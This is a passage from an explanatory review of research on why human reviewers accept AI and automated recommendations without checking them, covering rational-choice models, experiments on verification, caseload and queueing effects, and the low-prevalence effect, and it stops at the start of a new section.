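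The jumps occur partly because the model is linear in x. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of x, some workers delegate only part of their tasks and the change becomes smoother, but the harm from unchecked delegation remains. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) smooths the choice differently. People in its model solve a problem alone, accept the AI answer unchecked or verify it at a cost, and they choose better options more often, but not always. Under the same formula, with its decisiveness setting at 1, a worker choosing between manual work worth 2.0 and unchecked delegation worth 3.1 would delegate about 75 per cent of the time. An office of such workers would shift towards acceptance gradually.

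Huang and colleagues chose the default numbers to make these effects visible, so the thresholds of 0.18 and 0.37 don't describe any real office. Their model covers only one worker and one task, and it treats verification ability as fixed, so the worker doesn't learn from checking or lose skill by stopping.

Huang and colleagues show how real data could supply the numbers for their model, using a clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7 per cent of 38 cases, compared with 39.5 per cent when using the AI system and 36.8 per cent for the system alone. The clinician's average recorded time was longer with the system than without it. Huang and colleagues attributed part of this time to using the interface, and subtracting it gave a time saving of about a third. They also excluded cases in which the clinician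 appeared to have overridden a correct AI answer, because their model does not include false alarms.

The estimate of how much success mattered to the clinician is based on the assumption that the clinician chose the best possible level of checking effort. The exercise therefore cannot test whether people choose their effort rationally, because almost any level of effort can be made to look optimal by choosing the stakes to fit.

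### Rational choice or bias

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable feature of human thinking. They propose that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of doing a task alone, verifying the AI's answer and relying on it unchecked. They point out that people rarely use a suggested reply for an important email to their boss. In their maze experiments, people overrelied less when checking was easier or a correct answer paid more.

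Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which a person either accepts the AI answer or solves the problem alone. A rational person accepts when

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

A reviewer who solves a case herself takes 20 minutes and is right 90 per cent of the time. If the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong are together worth 100 minutes to her, she should accept advice from any system that is right at least 70 per cent of the time. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, because her own answer would often be better. But accepting would be efficient if the 100 minutes covered everything at stake for everyone. It becomes a problem when she leaves out other people's losses.

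Holstein and colleagues then had 180 people classify distorted images with AI advice. Each person had five minutes for up to 30 images and saw the AI's answer and its confidence. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 pence for solving an image correctly themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

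The first group accepted the advice without trying the image in 50.5 per cent of cases, compared with 13.0 per cent for the second group and 19.9 per cent for the third. Even without a bonus, people accepted the advice 73 per cent of the time on images where the system outperformed humans and 22 per cent of the time where humans outperformed the system. This selectivity is hard to reconcile with a general deference to machines.

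Less reliance did not always produce better answers. Accuracy was 64.3 per cent in the first group, 63.2 in the second and 65.3 in the third. In the second group, people often chose to solve an image and then gave the system's answer, and some said they did this to collect the bonus. The experiment shows people respond to payment, but it measured whether they did the task themselves, not whether they checked a recommendation. A bonus for not accepting is also a much more direct incentive than a reviewer's interest in being right.

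Experiments that raised the reward for accuracy gave more mixed results. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people playing for money asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers when it was available. That fits the checking rule, since a larger L should make people more careful. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), however, a bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve human raters' work or reduce their overreliance. When raters worked without AI assistance, their accuracy was 67.3 per cent with no bonus and 68.9 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus may have been too small, or the raters may already have been doing their best.

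In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks, with AI advice that was right in 28 of 40 cases. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus shrank if accuracy fell below 75 per cent. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and a £4.50 bonus shrank if accuracy fell below 90 per cent. The high-stakes group took longer over decisions with AI support, as the rule would suggest, but accepted more of the wrong advice, which is harder to reconcile with rational choice.

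In Huang and colleagues' model, more effort never reduces the chance of finding an error. Johnson suggests that people found it hard to confirm their own judgment in this task and deferred to the system under pressure. If so, they spent the extra time worrying about the answer more than testing it. The study is small, and the two groups rated the importance of the diagnosis about equally, so participants may not have felt much difference in the stakes. Even so, the result is reason enough not to treat longer deliberation as proof of a better check.

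The pilots who shut down the wrong engine in the simulator are stronger evidence for bias. Suppose that looking at the contrary readings took five seconds, that the error rate was 4 per cent, and that a look would catch 80 per cent of errors. Not looking would then be justified only if a wrong shutdown lost the pilot less than three minutes. A pilot in a simulator doesn't risk death, but surely minds failing at least as much as losing three minutes. On the attention-based account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a pilot may fail to take in a reading without deciding that it wasn't worth a look.

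Both explanations can be true of the same person. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the weighing of costs and benefits as subconscious, so a habit of accepting could count as a choice in their framework even if the reviewer never thought about it. A reviewer may also weigh the costs and benefits sensibly but be wrong about how often the system succeeds. In the default example above, a worker who thinks the AI system succeeds in 70 per cent of tasks, when the true figure is 65, needs a verification ability of 0.21 instead of 0.18 before checking seems worthwhile. Such a belief can last because a reviewer who never checks sees few of the errors that would correct it.

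Calling someone complacent requires a standard for how much checking would have been right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides one for a flight simulation by calculating the best way to divide attention between tasks. People with constantly reliable automation at first monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they improved over time, which looks more like learning than a fixed bias. In that model the best strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability, but under the checking rule it does, so a reviewer could look complacent by one standard and sensible by the other.

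It can also be rational to follow the system despite contrary evidence. Suppose a system is right in 96 of 100 cases, and a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of the wrong cases but also in 20 per cent of the right ones. The sign will appear in about 22 cases, and the system will be wrong in only about three of them. A reviewer who sees the sign and still accepts will usually be right. Only evidence that settles the matter, such as a payslip that disproves the debt, can show that she has made a mistake by her own standards.

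An experiment could test whether checking time or bias explains why reviewers accept recommendations without checking. Researchers would tell reviewers the true error rate, fix the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation, and vary only the time a check takes. Suppose a reviewer loses 200 minutes if she accepts a wrong recommendation, 4 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and a check catches 80 per cent of errors. A twenty-minute check is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds 625 minutes, so she has no reason to make it. If the check takes two minutes, the threshold falls to 62.5 minutes and she should start checking. If she understood the figures and still doesn't open the evidence, checking time cannot explain her acceptance. In other cases, the researchers could put conclusive contrary evidence on her screen and confirm that she had read it. Accepting the wrong recommendation would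 then save her no checking time, so bias would be the better explanation.

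## Experiments that measure how much people check

Most experiments on automated advice record only the final decision, so it is unclear whether people skipped the check or checked and missed the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people respond to AI answers that may be wrong. All 18 examine whether people rely on the answer, but only six also examine whether they verify it. The paper also distinguishes attempting a check from succeeding at it. To measure both, an experiment has to record what people look at and whether they then find the error.

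### Measures of checking

The simplest measure is whether someone opened the source that contains the evidence. It works well when one page is enough to answer the question, but it doesn't distinguish a glance from a careful reading. Researchers can also log how long the page stayed on the screen, how often the person clicked and how many pages they visited. These measures are more detailed, but a slow reader will look more careful than a fast one, and time spent daydreaming with the page open counts as viewing.

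Researchers also can't say how many minutes or clicks of checking are enough. Simulations of process control solve this problem. A participant runs a simulated plant while an automated aid diagnoses its faults. The researchers know which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis, so they can calculate the share of those readings that the participant looked at.

The choice of measure can change the result. *Check the box!*, the personnel-selection study, reports that participants in a simulation by Manzey and colleagues looked at fewer additional readings over time but kept checking the necessary ones. A count of all the readings they opened would have shown a decline in checking, even though they checked the readings that could expose a wrong diagnosis no less than before.

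### What alerts do to checking

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues recorded errors and checks. The 120 participants were in the last two years of medical school in Australia. Each scenario described a patient and listed medicines to prescribe, including one that was too dangerous for that patient. The students had to leave it out and prescribe the rest. A drug reference inside the prescribing system contained the information they needed.

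In some scenarios the system gave no alerts. In others it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. In the remaining scenarios it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one, so each student could make one omission error and one commission error. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the reference. They set no time limit.

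The 2017 paper reported the errors. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) then analysed the log of what the students had opened. The table combines the results of both papers. Simple scenarios had three medicines and complex ones had eight.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, simple scenario | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
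| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, complex scenario | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Left out the safe medicine, simple scenario | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Left out the safe medicine, complex scenario | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |
| Share of task time spent viewing references | 34.0% | 18.2% | 26.6% |

The last row covers only scenarios in which a student opened at least one reference, which were about 65 per cent of the total. It leaves out about a fifth of those because their timing data were missing or unusable. Eleven students never opened a reference, and 34 opened at least one in every scenario.

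Students with correct alerts could manage with less reading because the alert showed them where to look. They made far fewer errors than students without alerts and were about as likely to open the reference for the dangerous medicine. The fall from 34.0 to 18.2 per cent is therefore weak evidence of complacency.

Incorrect alerts did more harm. With them, significantly fewer students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine than with no alerts, probably because the lack of an alert for that medicine suggested it was safe. These students still spent more of their time on references than students with correct alerts did, presumably in part because they were reading about the medicine that had set off the false alarm. Total viewing time would therefore have been a poor measure of whether they checked the dangerous medicine.

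Students who did not open the decisive reference missed the danger more often, but many who opened it missed the danger too. With incorrect alerts, 46 per cent of those who opened it still prescribed the dangerous medicine, compared with 35 per cent when there were no alerts. Of the students who looked up the safe medicine, 45.9 per cent still followed an alert that wrongly flagged it, even though the researchers had told them to trust the reference over the alert.

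Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. That is plausible, since a student who didn't already know about the danger could learn of it only from the reference. But the students chose what to open, and those who knew more pharmacology may have been better at choosing the right page and understanding it. The differences in reading time were also modest, with students who missed the dangerous medicine spending 24.7 per cent of their time on references, compared with 28.4 per cent for those who caught it.

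A separate analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed the danger experienced a lower cognitive load than those who caught it. If overload caused the errors, as Lyell and Coiera's review proposed, the students who missed the danger should have had the higher load. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera instead describe the students as cognitive misers, people who prefer quick, adequate thinking to slower, more accurate thinking. This explanation fits omission errors better than commission errors, for which they found no difference in load.

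### When the check is longer or harder

The complex scenarios had eight medicines instead of three and nine additional facts about the patient instead of three, so a full check took many more steps. Students made no more errors in these scenarios than in the simpler ones, although more errors would be expected if longer checks produce more automation bias. They were also just as likely to open the decisive reference. Interrupting them with a dose calculation while they were reading did not significantly change how many errors they made.

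The share of time they spent reading references did change, falling from 33.6 per cent in simple scenarios to 19.5 per cent in complex ones. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for simple scenarios and 5 minutes 25 seconds for complex ones, so they read for roughly a minute in both. That is about 18 seconds per medicine in simple scenarios and 8 seconds in complex ones. These estimates are rough because the median times cover all scenarios, while the shares are averages for only those in which someone opened a reference.

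Students therefore seem to have spread about the same amount of reading over more medicines, without missing more dangers. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera call this puzzling and suggest that even the simple scenarios may have been complex enough to trigger the bias. That could be true, but it makes the theory hard to test unless someone can say in advance how complex a scenario must be to trigger it. The result counts against a simple rule that people accept more errors when a task has more steps.

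Maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues also support the theory. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and an AI suggestion of which was correct. The easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. The AI was simulated and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people had managed alone in pilot tests. The five studies had 731 participants, all recruited online.

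Participants who saw only a suggested exit had to solve the maze to check it. Others also saw an explanation, which showed the path to the exit either as a highlighted line or as written directions such as "left, up, right". Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants could find the error by following the highlighted line, but those with written directions had to translate each word into a move.

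The results tables give estimates from a statistical model. The estimates are consistent with log-odds, a common scale for yes-or-no outcomes, but they can't be percentage points because one interval extends to 154. If they are log-odds, the last column below shows the effect on someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions.

| Change | Estimated fall in overreliance | 95% interval | 50% would become |
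|---|---|---|---|
| Add a highlighted path, easy mazes | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 | 46% |
| Add a highlighted path, medium mazes | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 | 29% |
| Add a highlighted path, hard mazes | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 | 15% |
| Highlight the path instead of writing it, medium mazes | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 | 16% |
| Highlight the path instead of writing it, hard mazes | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 | 16% |
| Pay 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze, hard mazes | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 | 28% |

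Study 1 compared highlighted paths with no explanation, and the highlighting clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected an effect in the medium mazes. The estimate for those mazes is almost as large as the effect of the higher payment in Study 4, but much less precise. The data therefore don't rule out a benefit in medium mazes, though they are consistent with little or no benefit when a maze is easy to solve anyway.

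The largest effect in Study 1 came from the size of the maze. Among people who saw no explanation, the estimated log-odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were 3.97 higher in medium mazes than in easy ones. At that difference, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions in medium mazes would accept only about 2 per cent of them in easy ones. However, a larger maze is harder to solve as well as harder to check. The researchers also widened the gap in difficulty by dropping any easy maze that one of six testers got wrong, and any medium or hard maze that all six got right.

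The comparison in Study 2 between highlighted and written paths is better evidence for verification complexity, because the mazes, suggestions and errors were the same and only the work of checking differed. People accepted more wrong suggestions with written paths than with highlighted ones, and about as many as with no explanation.

Even this comparison changed two things at once. A highlighted line takes less time to follow, which reduces the effort of checking, and a line through a wall is easier to spot, which raises the detection probability. Either could have made checking more worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured which suggestions people accepted, but their analysis didn't include how long each person looked at the path, so it can't distinguish people who didn't follow the written directions from those who followed them and lost their place.

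An exploratory study with very small new groups tested how far overreliance could fall. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. This suggests that people rarely accept an answer they know to be wrong. But the display worked only because the researchers knew where the error was. If a real system could detect that its path crossed a wall, there would be little reason to have it recommend that path.

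In the last study, people could give up some of their pay for an explanation. They were willing to give up about 19 more credits out of 100 (just under two cents) for an explanation that highlighted the path than for a written one. The amount is tiny, but it suggests that people noticed the difference in effort and put a value on it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes after trying a different task. In two registered studies, people answered questions from either one paragraph of text or five, with or without the AI's answer highlighted. The researchers saw no sign of a large effect and stopped early. Many participants said they had skimmed or searched for key words, so five paragraphs may not have been much harder to check than one. Office files may be more like those paragraphs than like a maze, at least when the reviewer knows which word to look for.

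### Who checks, and whether it helps

How much people check often varies more from person to person than from case to case. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and automatically showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could continue the conversation with the chatbot, click a button for a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

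Eighty-two people opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions, 63 opened none, and 54 opened them for only some questions. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people opened such a website.

Participants' accounts of their own behaviour differed from the logs. In answers to an open question, 115 of them said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some may have checked with other AI tools, but the difference is a good reason to prefer logs to recollections.

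The prescribing students were less consistent. Only 45 of the 120 opened a reference in every scenario or in none, and differences between individuals accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in viewing time. This may be because the students could see that the alerts were on in some scenarios and off in others, whereas the chatbot's answers appeared equally confident on every question.

Yazan and colleagues attribute the decision to check mainly to a person's existing trust in chatbots. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open a website. But the researchers asked about trust after the task, so checking could also have affected trust. Someone who looked up three answers and found them wrong would have good reason to report less of it.

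People who opened more websites were not more accurate. This probably has more to do with the questions than with the value of checking. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer from the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, the chatbot could name French Guiana as the country with the most forest per person. French Guiana does have the most, but it is a French territory, so the correct answer at the time was Suriname. Someone who searched the web could easily find a page that seemed to confirm the error. A check against a source that shares the system's mistake has a low probability of detecting it, however long the check takes.

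People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but individuals were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more tools than usual, so the habit may be a sign of a more skilled user. Yazan and colleagues' suggestion that people verify answers with a second AI tool needs a direct test, because two systems that search the same web can make the same mistake.

Half the participants used a version of the chatbot with emojis and friendly phrases. Browsing records showed that they checked about as often as the others, but they agreed more with the chatbot's wrong answers.

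In the personnel-selection study *Check the box!*, by contrast, people who checked more chose better applicants. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. The overview page didn't reveal these errors, so participants had to open the applicants' individual pages to find them.

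The time, clicks and page visits at this deeper level all correlated with the number of suitable applicants chosen, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.49 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A correlation of 0.49 means that the amount of checking statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation in that number.

In the experimental part of the study, people who received a warning about system errors opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages in the first task, compared with 8.3 in the control group. However, they did not choose significantly more suitable applicants in either task. In the first task they chose 4.39 suitable applicants out of five, compared with 4.10 in the control group, and in the second they chose 4.39, compared with 4.46.

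The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group averaged more than four out of five. The warned group still rated its own decisions higher, at 4.26 on a five-point scale compared with 3.72 for the control group, so extra clicking can evidently make people more satisfied with decisions that are no better.

Participants who saw a single matching score checked less than those who saw separate ratings, but only on the overview page, where they spent 106 seconds in the first task compared with 181 seconds for the other group. The overview page could not reveal the errors, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the pages that could.

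### Rejecting correct advice

A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would have an overreliance score of zero, so a low score doesn't prove good judgment. Experiments also need to count how often people reject correct advice.

In the prescribing experiment, students overrode a correct alert and prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8.3 per cent of scenarios. They obeyed false alarms about 64 per cent of the time. The system's design may have contributed to this imbalance, because students could obey an alert by removing the medicine but had to give a reason to override it.

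Even so, if 95 of 100 alerts were correct, students who behaved as they did in the experiment would override about eight correct alerts and obey about three false ones.

In the chatbot study, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer. This improved their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong but reduced it when the chatbot was right. Their overall accuracy was slightly lower, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time, which should have favoured sceptics. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are worse than they think at guessing which questions a chatbot can answer.

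Some ways of reducing overreliance also lead people to accept fewer correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which this happened when people were made to think before they saw the AI's explanation. In their own experiments with hard mazes, however, highlighted paths also raised overall accuracy. A highlighted path helps people see where the AI went wrong and lets them confirm when it was right, which general suspicion of AI can't do.

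### Students, crowdworkers and professionals

Most of these participants were students or people doing paid tasks online. The best evidence here about professionals doing familiar work comes from schools. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient and whether it was labelled as coming from AI or a person. Each expert could then revise the score.

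The news site Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 working teachers in Greece took part. In the case it describes, the work deserved eight points, but the screen showed a score of five. Four of the work's five parts already had a tick, so a teacher could find the mistake by adding up the points.

Goulas and colleagues measured the "grading fairness gap", which is how far off a score remained after the teacher revised it. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that this gap was 22 per cent larger for harsh scores labelled as AI-generated than for the same scores labelled as human. The label made no significant difference for lenient scores.

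The work of checking was the same under both labels, so verification complexity cannot explain why the results differed. A belief that AI is more reliable at scoring might explain why some teachers did not add up the points, but it would not justify keeping a score they had found to be wrong. General deference to AI also does not explain why the label mattered only for harsh scores. The outcome is the final mark, so it doesn't show whether a teacher who kept a wrong score never did the sum or did it and kept the score anyway.

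Automation bias is unlikely to affect only novices, given the results for the teachers and for the radiologists whose accuracy fell when AI suggestions were wrong. Those results don't show that professionals check as little as students do. The prescribing students had limited knowledge of medicines, and Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera say their results best represent junior doctors entering practice. The students also had no queue of patients. A hospital doctor might know more but have less time to look things up.

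Crowdworkers differ from officials in other ways. The maze participants earned $4 for about twenty minutes, and choosing the wrong exit harmed nobody. Some enjoyed the puzzles, which may have made them more willing to check than an official with a stack of similar files. In the chatbot study, most people dropped out after learning that they had to install the browser extension. Those who stayed knew that researchers were recording the pages they visited, which could have made them check more than usual.

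Comparisons within these experiments are therefore more likely to apply to professionals than the absolute rates are. Doctors, too, will probably look less closely at medicines that the system hasn't flagged, but the experiment gives no good estimate of how often they will miss a dangerous one.

The measures may also need to change. An experienced doctor who remembers that a medicine is dangerous for patients with kidney disease can check the prescription without opening a reference, but a log would record no check. To study her, researchers would have to plant errors among her cases and see which ones she caught.

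## How caseload and rare errors reduce checking

A reviewer has 120 recommendations to handle in a 420-minute working day. A full check takes 20 minutes and a skim takes 30 seconds. Checking every case fully would take 40 hours. If she skims the rest, she has time for 18 full checks.

This example assumes that 4 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a full check finds 80 per cent of errors, and a skim finds none. The day's cases then contain 4.8 errors on average. If she picks the 18 cases she checks fully at random, they contain 0.72 of those errors, and she finds about 0.6. She accepts the other 4.2 of the day's errors. The table repeats the calculation for other caseloads.

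| Cases per day | Full checks she has time for | Share fully checked | Errors in the day's cases | Errors caught | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21 | 100% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 20 | 33% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 120 | 18 | 15% | 4.8 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 240 | 15 | 6% | 9.6 | 0.5 | 9.1 |

She catches about the same number of errors at each of these caseloads, because she has time for 15 to 21 full checks a day. If the office doubles her caseload from 120 to 240, she accepts nearly five more errors a day while working just as hard.

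The rule for a single case treats the reviewer's own time as the only drawback of checking. When other cases are waiting, a check also delays them, and the total delay grows with the length of the queue.

### The price of attention in a queue

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, calculate this extra burden with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In their model, cases arrive at random and a single team handles them. An AI system drafts each result with almost no human effort, and a reviewer spends some time checking it. If the reviewer misses an error, the case can come back later as extra work.

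The average time a case waits before the team starts on it is

average wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average time per case

where u is the share of the team's time that incoming work takes up, and v measures how much the time per case varies (its variance divided by the square of its mean). The first factor is 1 when the team is busy half the time and 9 when it is busy 90 per cent of the time. Suppose cases take an hour on average and v is 0.1. Adding 36 seconds to every case then lengthens the average wait by about one minute if the team is busy half the time, but by about 36 minutes if it is busy 90 per cent of the time.

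The cost of this delay is in effect a price on the reviewer's attention, which Bartolucci and Vivo call θ. The reviewer glances at a draft and estimates p, the chance that it is wrong. An escaped error causes a loss K, and checking removes the remaining risk at a rate κ per hour, so each further minute achieves less than the one before. The first moments of a check are worth κ × K × p per hour and cost θ per hour. She should therefore start checking only if

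p > θ ÷ (κK)

Once she starts, she should continue until the remaining risk has fallen to that same threshold. She passes any draft below the threshold unchecked.

The value of θ also depends on how much she checks. More checking lengthens the queue and raises θ, which makes her check less. The model's equilibrium is the point where the amount of checking and θ are consistent with each other.

Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which cases arrive at the same rate as before but more of them look risky. More drafts now need a check and more errors come back as rework, so the team is busy 62 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the average wait more than doubles. The chance of error below which a draft is accepted unchecked rises from 10.6 to 32.9 per cent. Under their formula, checking time falls from about 31 minutes to none for a draft with a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, and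 from 52 minutes to 18 for one with a 60 per cent chance.

Busy periods, such as the end of a financial quarter, often bring riskier cases as well as more of them. The extra cases leave reviewers even less time for each one, so they check drafts the least when the risk is highest.

The price in this model includes the delay to other people's cases, and K can include harm to customers, so even a conscientious reviewer would let more risky drafts through under pressure. A smaller caseload would help her more than a reminder to be careful. But the model's numbers are illustrative, and it assumes that she judges each draft's risk correctly and that escaped errors return to the same team. If a claimant pays a false debt without disputing it, the agency's queue looks shorter because the claimant has absorbed the loss.

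Automation can make people wait longer even when it shortens the average case. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a case takes an hour by hand. With AI, the reviewer spends 30 minutes on each draft, and 15 per cent of cases come back and take about two hours and twenty minutes more, so the average falls to 51 minutes. If a new case arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 to 42 minutes because the few long cases delay everyone behind them. In a much busier office, where nine cases arrive every ten hours, the time saved matters more and the wait falls from about five hours to about three.

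### What patent examiners do with less time

Patent examination provides large-scale evidence on the effect of time, although the examiners had no automated recommendation to check. An American examiner must grant a patent unless she can give a reason to refuse it, so granting is the default, much like accepting a recommendation, and refusing takes work.

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. The US Patent Office gives examiners less time per application as they rise in grade. For inventions in artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study to 23.4 at the highest. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, it falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2. Supervisors generally assign applications at random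 within a technical group, and the researchers compared each examiner with her own earlier record, so differences in strictness between examiners can't explain the results.

Examiners granted more patents as they rose through the grades. Their grant rate at the highest grade was 9 to 19 percentage points above their rate at the lowest, depending on the statistical model. The overall average was 68 per cent. With less time at higher grades, they also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most steps. An examiner can reject an invention as not new by finding one earlier document that covers it. To reject it as obvious, she usually has to piece together several documents and argue that combining them would have been obvious to a specialist.

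The jump in grants comes from the promotion itself rather than from the experience that accompanies it, because examiners who stayed at the highest grade became slightly stricter over the following years. The last promotions also reduced supervision, though grant rates rose at earlier promotions that left supervision unchanged.

Nobody established which of the extra patents were invalid. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. They found that patents granted after these promotions, which reduced examiners' time per application, were generally renewed and cited less often, which suggests lower quality. They estimate that giving every examiner as much time as the most junior grade gets would lower the overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points. That figure wouldn't apply to a benefits office, but the study is good evidence that skilled people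 accept more when they have less time per case.

### Why people miss rare errors

The daily arithmetic assumes that a full check finds 80 per cent of errors however rare they are. Experiments on visual search suggest that this percentage falls as errors become rarer. Participants look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and say whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original result by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of images contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

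Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to distinguish two possible reasons people miss rare targets. They might become worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or they might demand more evidence before saying that one is present. The effect on how much evidence people demanded was large, at 1.80 standard deviations, while the effect on their ability to tell targets from their surroundings was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

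The true effect may be smaller than reported, because small studies found more extreme results than large ones, a common sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, since the feedback was usually that they had correctly found nothing. Reviewers of benefit or insurance cases seldom get immediate feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, the opposite happens, and people start to count milder examples when clear ones become rare. A reviewer who gets no feedback might therefore raise more false alarms as clear errors become rare.

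Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in the title of their study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. The two explanations are compatible if people answer "absent" by default when their minds wander.

The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare ones, but the bursts also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people did not find more targets when extra test cases were inserted than when two people screened each image.

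Experiments on searches that last a few seconds are less relevant to a full check of a benefit claim. A reviewer who recalculates a $1,240 debt and gets $300 will notice the difference even if she hasn't seen an error for months. The experiments are more relevant to judgments without a clear answer, such as whether an employer's reply is evasive, and to the decision to stop looking for a missing document.

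Suppose an upgrade cuts the error rate from 4 to 1 per cent, and the reviewer's chance of detecting an error in a case she checks falls from 80 to 60 per cent. With 18 random checks a day, she used to catch an error about every two days and now catches one about every nine. She accepts fewer errors, about 1.1 a day instead of 4.2, but she sees much less evidence in her own work that checking is useful.

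Seeing a failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that nothing on the screen pointed out. When a task with such a defect came right after a visible failure, they resolved the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, and the paper treats the result only as suggestive.

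### Effort under a better system

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested directly whether people work less hard with a more accurate system. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job. They had to select candidates on mathematical ability alone. He could score their choices because the applications came from an international survey that had tested each person's maths. Some recruiters received no recommendations, and the others received recommendations that were perfect or about 85 or 75 per cent accurate. Those with recommendations knew how accurate their system was, and practised with it on eight applications before the 32 that counted.

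Recruiters with the 75 per cent system spent more time on each application than those with the 85 per cent system and followed their system's advice less often. They were also more accurate on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. They got a larger share of decisions right too, but that difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that the better system reduced effort is therefore stronger than the evidence that it led to worse decisions. Recruiters with either system did better on average than those with none.

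The difference came mostly from experienced recruiters, who were more likely to depart from the recommendations. This helped when the system was often wrong and hurt when it was perfect. Even the better system here was wrong in 15 per cent of cases, so the experiment can't show how much effort people would make at an error rate of 1 per cent.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* found a similar trade-off when participants searched for letters that a simulated system had marked with boxes. As the system became more accurate, participants became faster and more accurate overall, but they also accepted more of the boxes it had drawn around the wrong letter. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement, because the system gets most cases right.

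### How unchecked acceptance can spread

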